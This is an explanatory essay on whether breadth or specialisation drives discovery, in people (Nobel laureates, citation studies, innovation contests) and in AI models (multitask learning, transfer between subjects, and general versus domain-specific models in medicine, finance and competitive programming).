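Nobel laureates seem to have unusually varied interests. One of the studies that Güllich and colleagues used compared 510 laureates in the sciences with 2,900 members of the Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences. The laureates were more likely to have serious pursuits outside science, such as music, art, crafts and writing. A smaller study compared 45 German laureates with 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award. The laureates had more experience of other scientific disciplines and of work outside science, were less likely to have won a scholarship as students, and took longer to become professors.

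The comparison of hobbies relies largely on biographies and obituaries, and biographers have more reason to mention that a Nobel laureate played the violin than that a less famous scientist did. Success may also come before the hobby, since a famous scientist with a secure job has the time and money for sailing or sculpture. Or energy and curiosity might lead people both to do better science and to take up more hobbies, even if the hobbies contribute nothing to the science.

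The comparison is also weak evidence of how able the laureates were outside science, since a physicist can enjoy painting for forty years without being good at it. But the comparison is evidence against the idea that people have to give up everything else to make a major discovery.

### Unusual combinations

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi and colleagues, 2013) looks for breadth in the research itself. Brian Uzzi, Jones and two others analysed the references of 17.9 million papers. For every pair of journals, they counted how often papers cited both, and compared this with the number they would expect if the citations were shuffled at random:

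z = (observed number − expected number) / standard deviation of the shuffled numbers

A positive z means that a pair is more common than chance would predict, and a negative z means that it is rarer. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

Uzzi and colleagues called a paper conventional if its median z was in the upper half of all papers, and novel if at least about a tenth of its pairs were rarer than expected by chance. The table shows the percentage of papers from 1990 to 2000 that became hits, meaning they were among the 5% most cited after eight years.

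| | Novel | Not novel |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional | 5.33% | 2.05% |

Papers did best when most of their references were very conventional and a few were unusual. This pattern held across the decades from 1950 to 2000 and in most of 243 fields. Papers with unusual combinations of references but no conventional core did only slightly better than average.

Citations measure attention, which isn't the same as importance. A paper may both cite the usual journals and attract many readers because its subject is fashionable. Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans argued in 2014 that some of the pattern came from differences between disciplines and from a few prominent journals that publish work from every field.

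The results also describe papers rather than people. Half of the papers with three or more authors were novel, compared with 36% of those with one author, and the larger teams were no less conventional. A paper that combines chemistry and biology could come from one person who knows both fields or from a chemist and a biologist who know little of each other's field, and the reference list wouldn't show which.

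### Outsiders who solve other people's problems

In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) found that when companies held contests to get help from outside scientists, a scientist was more likely to win the further the problem was from their own field. The study covered 166 problems from the laboratories of 26 firms, posted between 2001 and 2005 by InnoCentive, a company that runs such contests. Most of the firms had already tried to solve their problem, some for years. More than 12,000 scientists took part, and the judges didn't know who had sent in each solution.

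This doesn't necessarily contradict the pivot penalty, because the two studies measure different things. Hill's team looked at the ordinary work of millions of researchers, whereas these companies posted problems that their own experts had mostly failed to solve. If the usual methods in a field could have solved a problem, the company probably wouldn't have posted it. Scientists also chose which problems to attempt. A physicist who enters a chemistry contest probably has a particular idea, and the results leave out the physicists who looked at the problem and had none.

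The outsiders were specialists too. In an earlier paper on the same contests, Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues (2007) found that a problem was more likely to be solved if it attracted specialised scientists with diverse interests. The solvers mainly relied on existing solutions. So a typical winner was a specialist who recognised that a method from one field would work in another. Holding a contest was a way to find the equivalent of a participant in the fortress and tumor experiment who already knew the fortress story and noticed the connection without a hint.

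The crowd provided breadth, but it left most of the problems unsolved. Lakhani (2006) reported that it solved 29.5% of the 166 problems, or about 49, which is impressive given that corporate laboratories had failed to solve them.

### The equal-odds rule

A large crowd also makes more attempts. Kilov thinks the number of attempts explains much of what looks like creative genius. He uses the equal-odds rule from Dean Keith Simonton's research on creativity. According to the rule, each new work has roughly the same chance of being a hit, so people who produce more have more hits, even if their work is no better on average.

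Suppose every paper has a 2% chance of being a hit. A scientist who writes 50 papers can expect one hit on average and has a 64% chance of at least one. A scientist who writes 200 can expect four on average and has a 98% chance of at least one.

Kilov suggests that scientists who make one breakthrough after another may simply be lucky. If 10,000 people each toss a fair coin 20 times, about 207 of them will get at least 15 heads, and an observer who met only those people might think they had a special technique. (Kilov puts the number at about ten, which understates his own case.)

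The odds aren't equal, however. In the pivot study, papers close to their authors' earlier work were more than three times as likely to be hits as those furthest from it. Kilov also cites a 2016 study by Roberta Sinatra and others, which found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. It also found lasting differences between scientists in how much impact they get out of their ideas. Luck may determine which of a scientist's papers succeeds, but it doesn't account for all the differences between scientists.

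The rule still gives another reason to be careful with the evidence for breadth. Prolific people have more chances to succeed and to try different things, so variety and success would go together even if variety didn't help. For example, a composer with many earlier works across all genres has also had a lot of practice composing.

### From people to machines

People specialise largely because learning takes so long. If reaching the frontier of a field takes ten years, somebody who starts at 20 and retires at 65 could learn four fields and have five years left to use them. The next person has to start from the beginning. But developers can train one model on many fields and run thousands of copies of it, so the burden of knowledge is a much weaker reason for a machine to specialise.

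Computers can also change how deep a person's expertise needs to be. Kilov describes a 1998 chess match in which Garry Kasparov and his opponent could both use computers. Kasparov had beaten the same player 4–0 a month before, but this match ended 3–3. The computers did the tactical calculation, so Kasparov's greater skill at it no longer gave him an advantage.

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) uses the difference between people and machines to reach the opposite conclusion. Very narrow jobs bore people, damage their health and make their work feel pointless. Machines don't have these problems, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues think the usual case against specialisation in human work doesn't apply to machines.

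They are right that boredom doesn't apply to machines, but short careers don't either. If we exclude the human reasons for breadth, we should also exclude the human reasons for narrowness. Much of the evidence from top performers then becomes irrelevant to AI. Güllich and colleagues suggest that varied practice may benefit people by helping them find the discipline that suits them, protecting them from burnout and injury, or making them better learners. Only the last of these has an obvious counterpart in machines.

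Machines have limits too. Computation costs money, and a developer who trains a model on law and poetry could have spent the same budget on more chemistry. Copying a model doesn't create more data. If only 200 patients in the world have a disease, a thousand copies of a medical model have only those 200 patients to learn from. More attempts help only if somebody can recognise the successes, which is quick for a mathematical proof that a computer can check but slow and expensive for a drug that has to go through clinical trials.

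Narrow tools are also easier to test. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of SHA-256, a procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Because it does only one thing, experts have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and a huge amount of software now relies on it. Nobody can test a general model that thoroughly on everything people might ask it to do.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also discuss a statistical result that favors breadth. Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that when people estimate three or more averages from noisy data, they can be more accurate overall if they adjust the estimates together than if they treat each one separately. In a well-known example, Bradley Efron and Carl Morris predicted the batting averages of 18 baseball players from their first 45 times at bat. Moving every player's early average towards the group average cut the total squared error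 by a factor of about 3.5.

The guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate for an unusual player can get worse. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that combining data may take much more computation and that it allows false data from one source to affect every estimate. A hospital that cares about one disease might prefer a separate model. But Stein's result applies to machines as well as people, because it doesn't depend on lifespan or boredom.

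### Deep discoveries and narrow discoverers

The argument for specialised AI merges the claim that each discovery needed deep knowledge with the separate claim that the person who made it had to be a narrow specialist. The evidence for the first claim is strong. Inventors take longer to get started, researchers do worse on unfamiliar subjects, the most cited papers are mostly conventional, and even successful outsiders bring knowledge from their own speciality.

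A team can make up for the narrowness of its members. Suppose a problem requires a score of 80 in both chemistry and statistics. A chemist who scores 80 in chemistry and 20 in statistics can't solve it alone, but can solve it with a statistician who has the reverse scores. Somebody who scores 50 in both can't solve it and wouldn't add anything to the team. Somebody who scores 80 in both can solve it alone, without having to explain chemistry to a statistician, but such people are rare because mastering both fields takes so long.

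A model might reach 80 in both subjects, or training it on statistics might use up capacity that it needed for chemistry. We can't tell from the careers of Nobel laureates which is more likely. Researchers can test this by training one model on chemistry alone and another on both subjects, then giving both models the same chemistry test, an experiment that would take decades with children.

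## Does training on many subjects make an AI system better at each?

Researchers have run many experiments like the one with chemistry and statistics. Training a system on extra subjects often helps it, but can also make it worse.

### When examples are scarce

A developer who wants an AI system to write sonnets like Shakespeare's will do better to train a model on a huge range of English text and then fine-tune it on the sonnets than to train it on the sonnets alone. Shakespeare published 154 of them, totalling fewer than 20,000 words. That is far too little text to learn English from, let alone rhyme, metre and what people say in love poems. If a trillion Shakespearean sonnets existed, training on nothing else might be the best plan.

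Training on novels and letters helps a model write sonnets because most of what a sonnet writer needs to know is also useful for writing those. The model then has to learn only the rest from sonnets. Similarly, developers of translation systems train one system on many languages to help with those that have few written texts.

When data on a subject is scarce, developers have a reason to train a model on other subjects too, but the finished system doesn't have to be good at all of them. For example, a developer who only needs a model to write sonnets can fine-tune it for that, even if it gets worse at drafting contracts.

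### How much sharing can help

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first appeared in 2000) gives a mathematical version of this argument. In one of its examples, recognizing a handwritten "A" and recognizing a handwritten "B" are separate tasks, but straightening a tilted character helps with both. A system that learns many such tasks together can learn to straighten characters once and use that skill for all of them. Baxter also describes an experiment in which he and Peter Bartlett used 400 Japanese characters to train a measure of how alike two images are, then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 new characters.

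Baxter proved that the number of examples needed for each task falls as the number of related tasks grows, down to the number that would be enough if the system already had the right shared features. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, proved limits on the error itself. Leaving out constants and a small term for bad luck in the data, the limits have roughly this form:

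error per task ≈ √(S / (n × T)) + √(P / n)

T is the number of tasks, and n is the number of examples of each. S is the complexity of the part that all the tasks share, and P is the complexity of the part specific to each task. Examples from all the tasks help the system learn the shared part, so S is divided by n × T. Only a task's own examples help the system learn the part specific to that task.

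Suppose S is 10,000, P is 100 and there are 1,000 examples of each task. For one task, the sum is √10 + √0.1, or about 3.5. For a hundred tasks, it is √0.1 + √0.1, or about 0.63. A system that learned only one task would need about 30,000 examples of it to bring the sum down to 0.63.

With a million examples per task, the sum is only 0.11 for one task, and a hundred tasks reduce it to 0.02. This leaves much less to gain, so training on many tasks helps most when data is scarce. Sharing also does little if most of what must be learned is specific to each task. If we swap the numbers, making S 100 and P 10,000, a hundred tasks with 1,000 examples each only reduce the sum from 3.5 to 3.2. Maurer and colleagues likewise conclude that learning tasks together is sometimes not worth the effort.

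The formula gives an upper limit on error, so these figures can be higher than 1 even though an error rate can't. Real errors may be far below that limit. The formula is useful for ranking cases, but not for predicting how often a system will be wrong.

It also assumes that the tasks share structure. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) studies what happens when a system that has learned the shared part meets a new task. With the original numbers, the system would need on the order of 100 examples instead of about 10,100. But this holds only if the earlier tasks were diverse enough to cover whatever the new one needs. A hundred tasks about color won't teach a system to recognise shapes. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2024) likewise requires the earlier tasks to be informative about the new one.

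### When tasks interfere

The formula leaves out negative transfer because it assumes that one shared part suits every task, when in practice the shared part may be a compromise. Suppose a system predicts delivery times and can store only one number, the minutes a van takes to travel a mile. The right number is 2 in a small town and 6 in a big city. If the system trains equally on both, it will settle on about 4, which is wrong for each, whereas a separate system for each place would be right.

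A larger system could avoid the problem by storing both numbers. Sharing one number could even help if the right numbers were 2.0 and 2.1 and the town had records of only three deliveries.

*Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a general mathematical model. When weakly related tasks compete for limited capacity, some negative transfer is unavoidable.

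Learning tasks one after another adds a further risk, because fine-tuning on a new task can change parts of a network that an old task relied on, and nothing in the new data corrects the damage. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned language models on one task and tested them on a very different one. Translating a text and judging whether it is positive or negative would be such a pair. Across 24 pairs, the models generally got worse at the task they had not been fine-tuned on.

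The loss tended to be larger when the two tasks relied on more of the same internal parts, and protecting those parts recovered some of it. Sharing parts therefore helps only if both tasks need them to work in the same way.

### Does learning to program improve reasoning?

Developers usually include computer code in a language model's training data, and many believe it improves reasoning as well as programming. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, tested this by training 64 fairly small models on different mixtures of text and code. Compared with training on text alone, their best mixture improved reasoning in ordinary language by 8.2% and knowledge of the world by 4.2%. These are relative gains, so an 8.2% improvement would raise a score of 50 to about 54.

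In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion. They trained one model on a collection of about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and another on the same collection with the computer programs replaced by more of everything else. The model trained on programs scored 14% lower on mathematics, on average. It did 47% worse on olympiad problems, but about equally well on school word problems.

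In the same study, including mathematics in the training raised scores on one set of competitive programming problems by 37% but lowered scores on a test of reasoning about code by 17%.

The two teams counted different things as code. Zhao's team removed only standalone programs, without comments or explanations, and kept pages that mix code with prose. Aryabumi's team also counted web formatting languages and material from programming forums. Zhao and colleagues think that worked explanations produced many of the gains that others had credited to code. They support this with a test in which they replaced some of their ordinary mathematical text with more structured, step-by-step material, keeping the total amount of mathematics the same. Performance on mathematics rose by about 18% on average, although scores on the school word problems fell by 6%.

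A fixed training budget also makes it hard to tell interference from lack of practice. When Zhao's team removed code, other subjects filled the space, so the model was trained on more mathematics. The model with code may have done worse partly because it had less mathematics to learn from. A developer with a fixed budget faces this loss whatever the cause, but one who can add code without removing anything else might not.

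Other studies have found further exceptions. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty et al., 2025), models trained on more code did better at mathematics and tasks with structured output, but could do worse at tasks that rely on grammar or knowledge of the world. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), small models trained on more code did worse on questions about everyday physical events and somewhat better on questions about social situations. According to the paper, such results may not hold for larger models.

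### Does training in mathematics help elsewhere?

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two copies of a general model trained on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. The other wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right, a method called reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

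| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

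Both copies became much better at mathematics by similar amounts. But imitation made the model worse at four of the other five subjects, while reinforcement learning made it at least slightly better at all five. Huan and colleagues saw the same contrast in more than 20 models from other developers, although those models also differed in size and training data.

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) offers an explanation. Imitation pushes a model towards every word of somebody else's solution, including habits of style irrelevant to the answer. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and training favors those that score above the group's average, so whatever all the solutions have in common cancels out. The remaining changes to the model are smaller and interfere less with other tasks.

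Some apparent transfer between subjects comes from learning how to answer test questions. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements improved from 13% to 65% on a separate set of mathematics problems. Its first score was low largely because it didn't give its answers in the required format. An initial stage of imitation training taught it the format and raised its score to 55%. Reinforcement learning added the last 10 points, which are the best evidence of transfer.

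It is also hard to tell whether a model has learned something new. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), researchers trained a small general model on one of four subjects at a time, and its mathematics score rose by about 20 points whichever subject they chose. Since other subjects helped about as much as mathematics itself, the training probably brought out an ability the model already had. But the model hardly improved at logic or puzzles unless it was trained on them directly. Training on science, for example, raised its logic score only from 1.5% to 3.9%.

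Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), rewarding a model for good replies to open-ended requests improved its mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did, but rewarding it for answers that a program could check helped its open-ended replies much less. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) found that subjects differ sharply in how much training on them helps with others, and proposed choosing training material partly by how well it transfers.

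### One subject or five

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes an experiment similar to the one with chemistry and statistics. The researchers made five specialists by training copies of one small language model with reinforcement learning, each on a different subject. They trained a sixth copy on all five subjects together.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on that subject only | Trained on all five |
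|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 51.3 | 70.4 | 73.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 52.0 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| Using software tools (BFCL v3) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 |

The broad model beat the specialist in three subjects, lost in programming and roughly tied in science. It also trained on fewer mathematics problems than the specialist did, about 63% as many if it drew problems evenly from the combined collection.

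The differences are small, however. The mathematics test has 30 problems, so a three-point difference is about one problem. All six copies had also already trained on 14 million examples from several fields. The experiment shows that a broad final stage of training did about as well as a narrow one, but it didn't test a model that had learned only mathematics.

The mathematics specialist scored highest in science, with 58.5%. The researchers suggest that the science test depends more on logic and calculation than on scientific knowledge. But training on any one of the other four subjects alone barely improved the use of software tools. Those subjects helped only when the model also practised with tools.

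### Robots

Robots are a good test of the argument from scarce data, because a person usually has to guide the robot by hand to record each example. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, compares robot-control systems trained on about 1,700 hours of recordings with systems trained from scratch on one task. The recordings included more than 500 of the team's own tasks. In the trials with real robots, the people running the trials didn't know which system was in control.

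After fine-tuning on the task being tested, the broad systems did better overall than the single-task systems. On 16 familiar tasks in simulation, they clearly won on 3 in normal conditions and on 10 when conditions differed from those in training, and clearly lost on one under each set of conditions.

The broad systems also learned new tasks from less data. In simulation, they needed less than 30% of the examples that a single-task system needed to do equally well. When a real robot had to set a breakfast table, a broad system fine-tuned on 15% of the examples beat a single-task system trained on all of them. Adding more tasks to the broad training helped further, and the team concluded that it mattered most when there were few examples of the new task, which is consistent with the formula.

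Without fine-tuning, the broad system performed about as well as the single-task systems in simulation and worse than them on real robots in normal conditions. A data-processing error that the team discovered afterwards may have contributed to this. The best results in the study came from broad training followed by specialisation.

Other robot studies also suggest that the benefit depends on how closely the tasks are related. In *RoboAgent* (2023), a system that learned four tasks involved in heating soup did better on most of them than single-task systems, and also better than a system that had learned every activity in the study. In *Being-H0.5* (2026), specialists were strongest overall, but a general system was close behind and sometimes ahead where tasks overlapped. *StarVLA-α* (2026) compared training the same design on one collection of tasks with training it on all of them. The jointly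 trained version was competitive on most collections and 3.5% better on a difficult set of 24 tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found that robots that practised many tasks by trial and error also got better at tasks they hadn't practised.

Comparisons between different designs are harder to interpret. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports that a single general system beat most specialists, but the specialists also differed from it in ways other than the range of their training. In *DexJoCo* (2026), the large general system π0.5 had the highest success rate, but a much smaller system trained from scratch performed comparably.

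General and specialised training can also be hard to separate. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported in *π0.7* (2026) that one general model could fold laundry, make espresso and build boxes as well as the company's earlier specialised models. But the general model was trained partly on recordings of those specialised models performing tasks, so narrow training contributed to its success.

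Another of the company's tests provides better evidence of transfer. π0.7 folded laundry with a pair of industrial robot arms, although its training included no laundry folding with those arms. It succeeded as often as experienced human operators did when they first tried to fold laundry with the arms.

### Do correlated scores show transfer?

AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, much as people do. The research organisation Epoch AI uses this pattern to combine many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope a. It then finds the values that best fit the recorded results, using this formula:

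expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model ten points more capable should score about 73%. Because the tests overlap, Epoch can compare two models that have never taken the same test.

A single number can summarise a model's test results only because scores on different tests rise together. Yangjun Ruan and others reported in 2024 that a single dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation in standard test scores among dozens of models. But that number misses a smaller second pattern that Epoch identified in 2025, in which Anthropic's Claude models were relatively good at tasks that require many actions and relatively weak at mathematics and images.

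AI models' scores on different subjects could rise together even if training on one subject didn't improve performance on any other. Anna was better than Ben at both chess and French because she learned faster. Similarly, one model may be better than another at both chemistry and law because its training included more text on each.

Larger and newer models are usually trained with more computation and more data in almost every field. Ruan's team found that within a family of models, the main dimension rose steadily with training computation. To detect transfer, a researcher has to keep the amount of chemistry data the same, add law data, and see whether the chemistry score changes.

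Correlated scores can hide negative transfer. In Zhao's experiment, code took up room that mathematics could have used. But a larger model trained on more of both would probably do better at both, so someone who looked only at the scores might conclude that programming and mathematics help each other.

Companies may also improve each subject separately. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the deep-learning group Google Brain, argues in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that improving a model's knowledge is more piecemeal than people realise. Developers have already used most of the open information on the web. To make a model good at a particular programming language or a specialised area of healthcare, they may have to find or create a lot of data on it, remove the poor material and prepare the rest. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may build many simulated environments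 where it can practise. If companies do this for every field that the popular tests cover, scores will rise together even without much transfer between subjects.

Ng considers language models much more general than earlier systems, and he expects a combination of piecemeal work and limited generalisation to keep progress rapid. His account suggests that transfer may reduce the work each field needs, but isn't enough to make a model an expert in every field. The robots at the Toyota Research Institute also needed examples of each new task, but far fewer because they had already learned hundreds of other tasks.

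## Do general or specialised models do better in medicine, finance, programming and mathematics?

Researchers studying transfer can train two copies of one model and vary only the range of subjects each is trained on. A hospital or bank has to choose between finished products, which also differ in size, age and price. Since 2023, general models have outperformed specialised ones in many comparisons of such products, but the specialised models were often older or much smaller.

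### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, the general and specialised systems should be about the same age, because AI improves so quickly that a year's difference can decide the result. They should use similar amounts of computation, both in training and when answering. If one can search the web or run programs, the other should be able to as well.

Neither the general nor the specialised model should have been trained on the test questions. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions, but its training data included 20 of the 100 questions in a test. It will probably get those 20 right, along with 48 of the other 80. It will then score 68%, beating a rival that wasn't trained on any of the questions and got 65% right.

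People use the word "specialised" for very different systems. Google DeepMind built AlphaGeometry only to do geometry. Med-PaLM 2 is a general language model that Google fine-tuned for medicine. A clinic can also specialise a general model without retraining it, by giving it instructions, examples and a search tool. If Med-PaLM 2 beats the general model it came from, that is evidence for adding medical training but not against broad training, because Med-PaLM 2 had both.

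### Medicine

For years the standard test was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In late 2022 Stanford University's PubMedGPT, trained only on biomedical text, held the record with 50.3%. Google researchers then reached about 67% with both the general model PaLM and Med-PaLM, a version they had adapted for medicine. But PaLM had 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with PubMedGPT's 2.7 billion, so the difference in scores is only weak evidence that broad training helps.

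Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% in May 2023. That November, Harsha Nori and others at Microsoft got 90.2% from GPT-4 without any further training. Their method, Medprompt, had three steps:

1. Find five practice questions similar to the new one, and show them to GPT-4 with explanations it had written earlier.
2. Have GPT-4 reason step by step before it answers.
3. Repeat this with the answer options in a different order each time, and take the most common answer.

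The test has 1,273 questions, so GPT-4's lead was about 47 questions. This comparison was fairer than the one with PubMedGPT, because both models were recent and both scores came from combining several answers. GPT-4 did receive some medical material, since the practice questions came from MedQA's own training set. A year later, Nori's team reported that o1-preview, a newer general model from OpenAI, scored 96.0% without Medprompt.

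With scores that high, MedQA could no longer separate the best models. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models on medical cases chosen to exclude anything they might have trained on, and concluded that general models consistently beat medical ones. One exception in its results was Baichuan M3, a Chinese company's medical model. It scored 25.6%, below the general model Grok 4.1 (28.3%) but well above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.1%). Medical models also did well for their size, so they might compare better with general models if both used the same amount of computation.

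Comparing a medical model with the general model it came from is a cleaner way to measure the effect of medical training. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) compared such pairs on questions that required models to appraise biomedical articles. The researchers counted only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If one model got 12 of these questions right and the other got 8 right, for example, luck could easily explain the difference. Only one pair differed by more than luck would explain, and in that pair the general model, Qwen3-8B, did better than the medical model built from it.

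*HIVMedQA* (2025), a test about treating HIV, also found that medical fine-tuning gave no advantage over general models, except in Google's MedGemma, which often came second. The researchers suggest that a model fine-tuned on textbooks and journals can lose some of the flexibility it needs for ambiguous cases, and that these texts leave out the informal way clinicians talk and work.

*HealMed* (2026) appears at first to show a large gain from specialisation. The table shows average scores across several languages on questions from MMLU-Pro, a widely used exam.

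| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General | about 71% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | Medical, made from Qwen2.5-72B | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning before it answers | General | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, answering directly | General | 37.8% |

HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 14 points higher than the model it was built from, but its developers had also trained it to reason at length before answering. Qwen3-32B, a newer general model, gained 20 points from reasoning this way without any extra medical training, and it outscored both HuatuoGPT-o1 and the model HuatuoGPT-o1 was built from. Much of HuatuoGPT-o1's gain may therefore have come from learning to reason, which it practised on medical problems.

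### Clinical tools

Doctors mostly use products such as OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature and writes an answer with references, rather than using fine-tuned models directly. Krithik Vishwanath and others compared OpenEvidence and a similar product, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The general models did better, and GPT-5 did best, on 1,000 items from MedQA and HealthBench, which grades replies to health questions against criteria written by doctors.

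OpenAI made both GPT-5 and HealthBench, so the company's idea of a good answer may have shaped both the model and the test. According to a reply to the study, cited in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), limited benchmarks restrict what the study can conclude.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found the opposite when experts compared answers to questions from actual clinical work. OpenEvidence came first. The researchers turned the experts' preferences into a "worth", w, for each system, using a standard model of comparisons that allows for ties:

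probability that A beats B = w(A) / [w(A) + w(B) + ν × √(w(A) × w(B))]

ν is larger when ties are more common. OpenEvidence has a worth of 1 by definition. Against a rival with a worth of 0.4, it would win 71% of the time if there were no ties. If ν were 0.5, it would win 58% of the time, tie 18% and lose 23%.

Both studies can be right. A licensing exam tests knowledge that a large model has already absorbed, whereas a doctor with a patient may need a short answer that cites the right trial. A tool built to give such answers can do worse on the exam. Neither exam scores nor expert preferences measure whether patients get better. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) noted that there was still no conclusive evidence from everyday practice that medical models consistently beat general ones.

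### Finance

The financial data company Bloomberg built its own language model, *BloombergGPT* (2023), because it reasoned that most of its applications were in finance and that general models couldn't replace specialised ones there. Drawing on financial documents it had collected over forty years, Bloomberg trained the model on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text, so the model was only partly specialised.

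Bloomberg compared its 50-billion-parameter model, BloombergGPT, with three general models, GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM. BloombergGPT did far better on financial tasks overall. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), its biggest lead was in judging whether a text was positive or negative about a company. The much larger BLOOM was slightly better at picking out names.

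None of those three was the strongest general model of the time. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before Bloomberg's announcement. One of the public tests, ConvFinQA, asks a series of connected questions about a company's accounts, most of which need some arithmetic. *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025) gives these scores:

| | Exact answers |
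|---|---|
| BloombergGPT | 43% |
| People without financial expertise | 47% |
| GPT-4, without worked examples | 69–76% |

The models were almost the same age, but GPT-4 had used far more computation. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. BloombergGPT has 50 billion parameters and trained on about 569 billion tokens, so it needed about 6 × 50 billion × 569 billion, or 1.7 × 10^23, operations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25, more than a hundred times as many. ConvFinQA also tests arithmetic and careful reading as much as financial knowledge, and a larger model would have learned those skills from many kinds of text.

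Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on Bloomberg's twelve internal tasks, where its private data might have helped most. On public tasks, general models didn't always win. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) found that GPT-4 did worse than a much smaller model at recognising names in financial agreements when the smaller model had trained on that task.

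Later work has mostly fine-tuned existing models instead of training new ones from scratch. In 2025 Zhaowei Liu and others introduced Fin-R1, a model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on about 60,000 financial examples, using answers from DeepSeek-R1, a general model nearly a hundred times larger. Fin-R1 scored 85% on ConvFinQA, compared with 82% for DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek-R1 led by 78.2 to 75.2 across five financial tests.

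Fin-R1's training included practice questions from ConvFinQA, so it had an advantage on that benchmark that it wouldn't have with a new kind of question. This may not matter to a bank that asks the same kind of question a million times a day. For that bank, a small model that matches a much larger one on the bank's task is the better purchase, even though it learned much of what it knows from the larger model.

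### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) is unusually informative because one company compared a general model, a specialised version of it and a later general model. The contest was the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), in which secondary-school students have ten hours to solve six hard programming problems. OpenAI took its general model o1, trained it further on programming and gave it a strategy designed for the contest. This system, o1-ioi, worked as follows:

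1. It wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem.
2. It made up 256 test inputs and grouped together the programs that gave the same outputs.
3. It ranked the groups with a learned measure of quality, and penalised programs that failed tests.
4. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants, starting with the hardest parts.

The system scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the human field. It would have scored 156 by submitting 50 programs at random. With 10,000 submissions allowed, it would have scored 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. The system could therefore write winning programs, but it often failed to select them for submission.

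OpenAI later ran a newer model, o3, on the same six problems, and it scored 396 points without the contest strategy. OpenAI sampled about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted only the 50 on which o3 had done the most computation. In training, o3 had learned ways to check its programs, much as one would expect from the bitter lesson. For example, it would write a slow but simple program and compare its output with that of the fast one.

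OpenAI also measured how much each step of specialisation added, using simulated contests on the website Codeforces:

| System | Rating | Better than |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89% of competitors |
| o1-ioi, after extra training in programming | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi, with the full strategy | 2214 | 98% |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | 99.8% |

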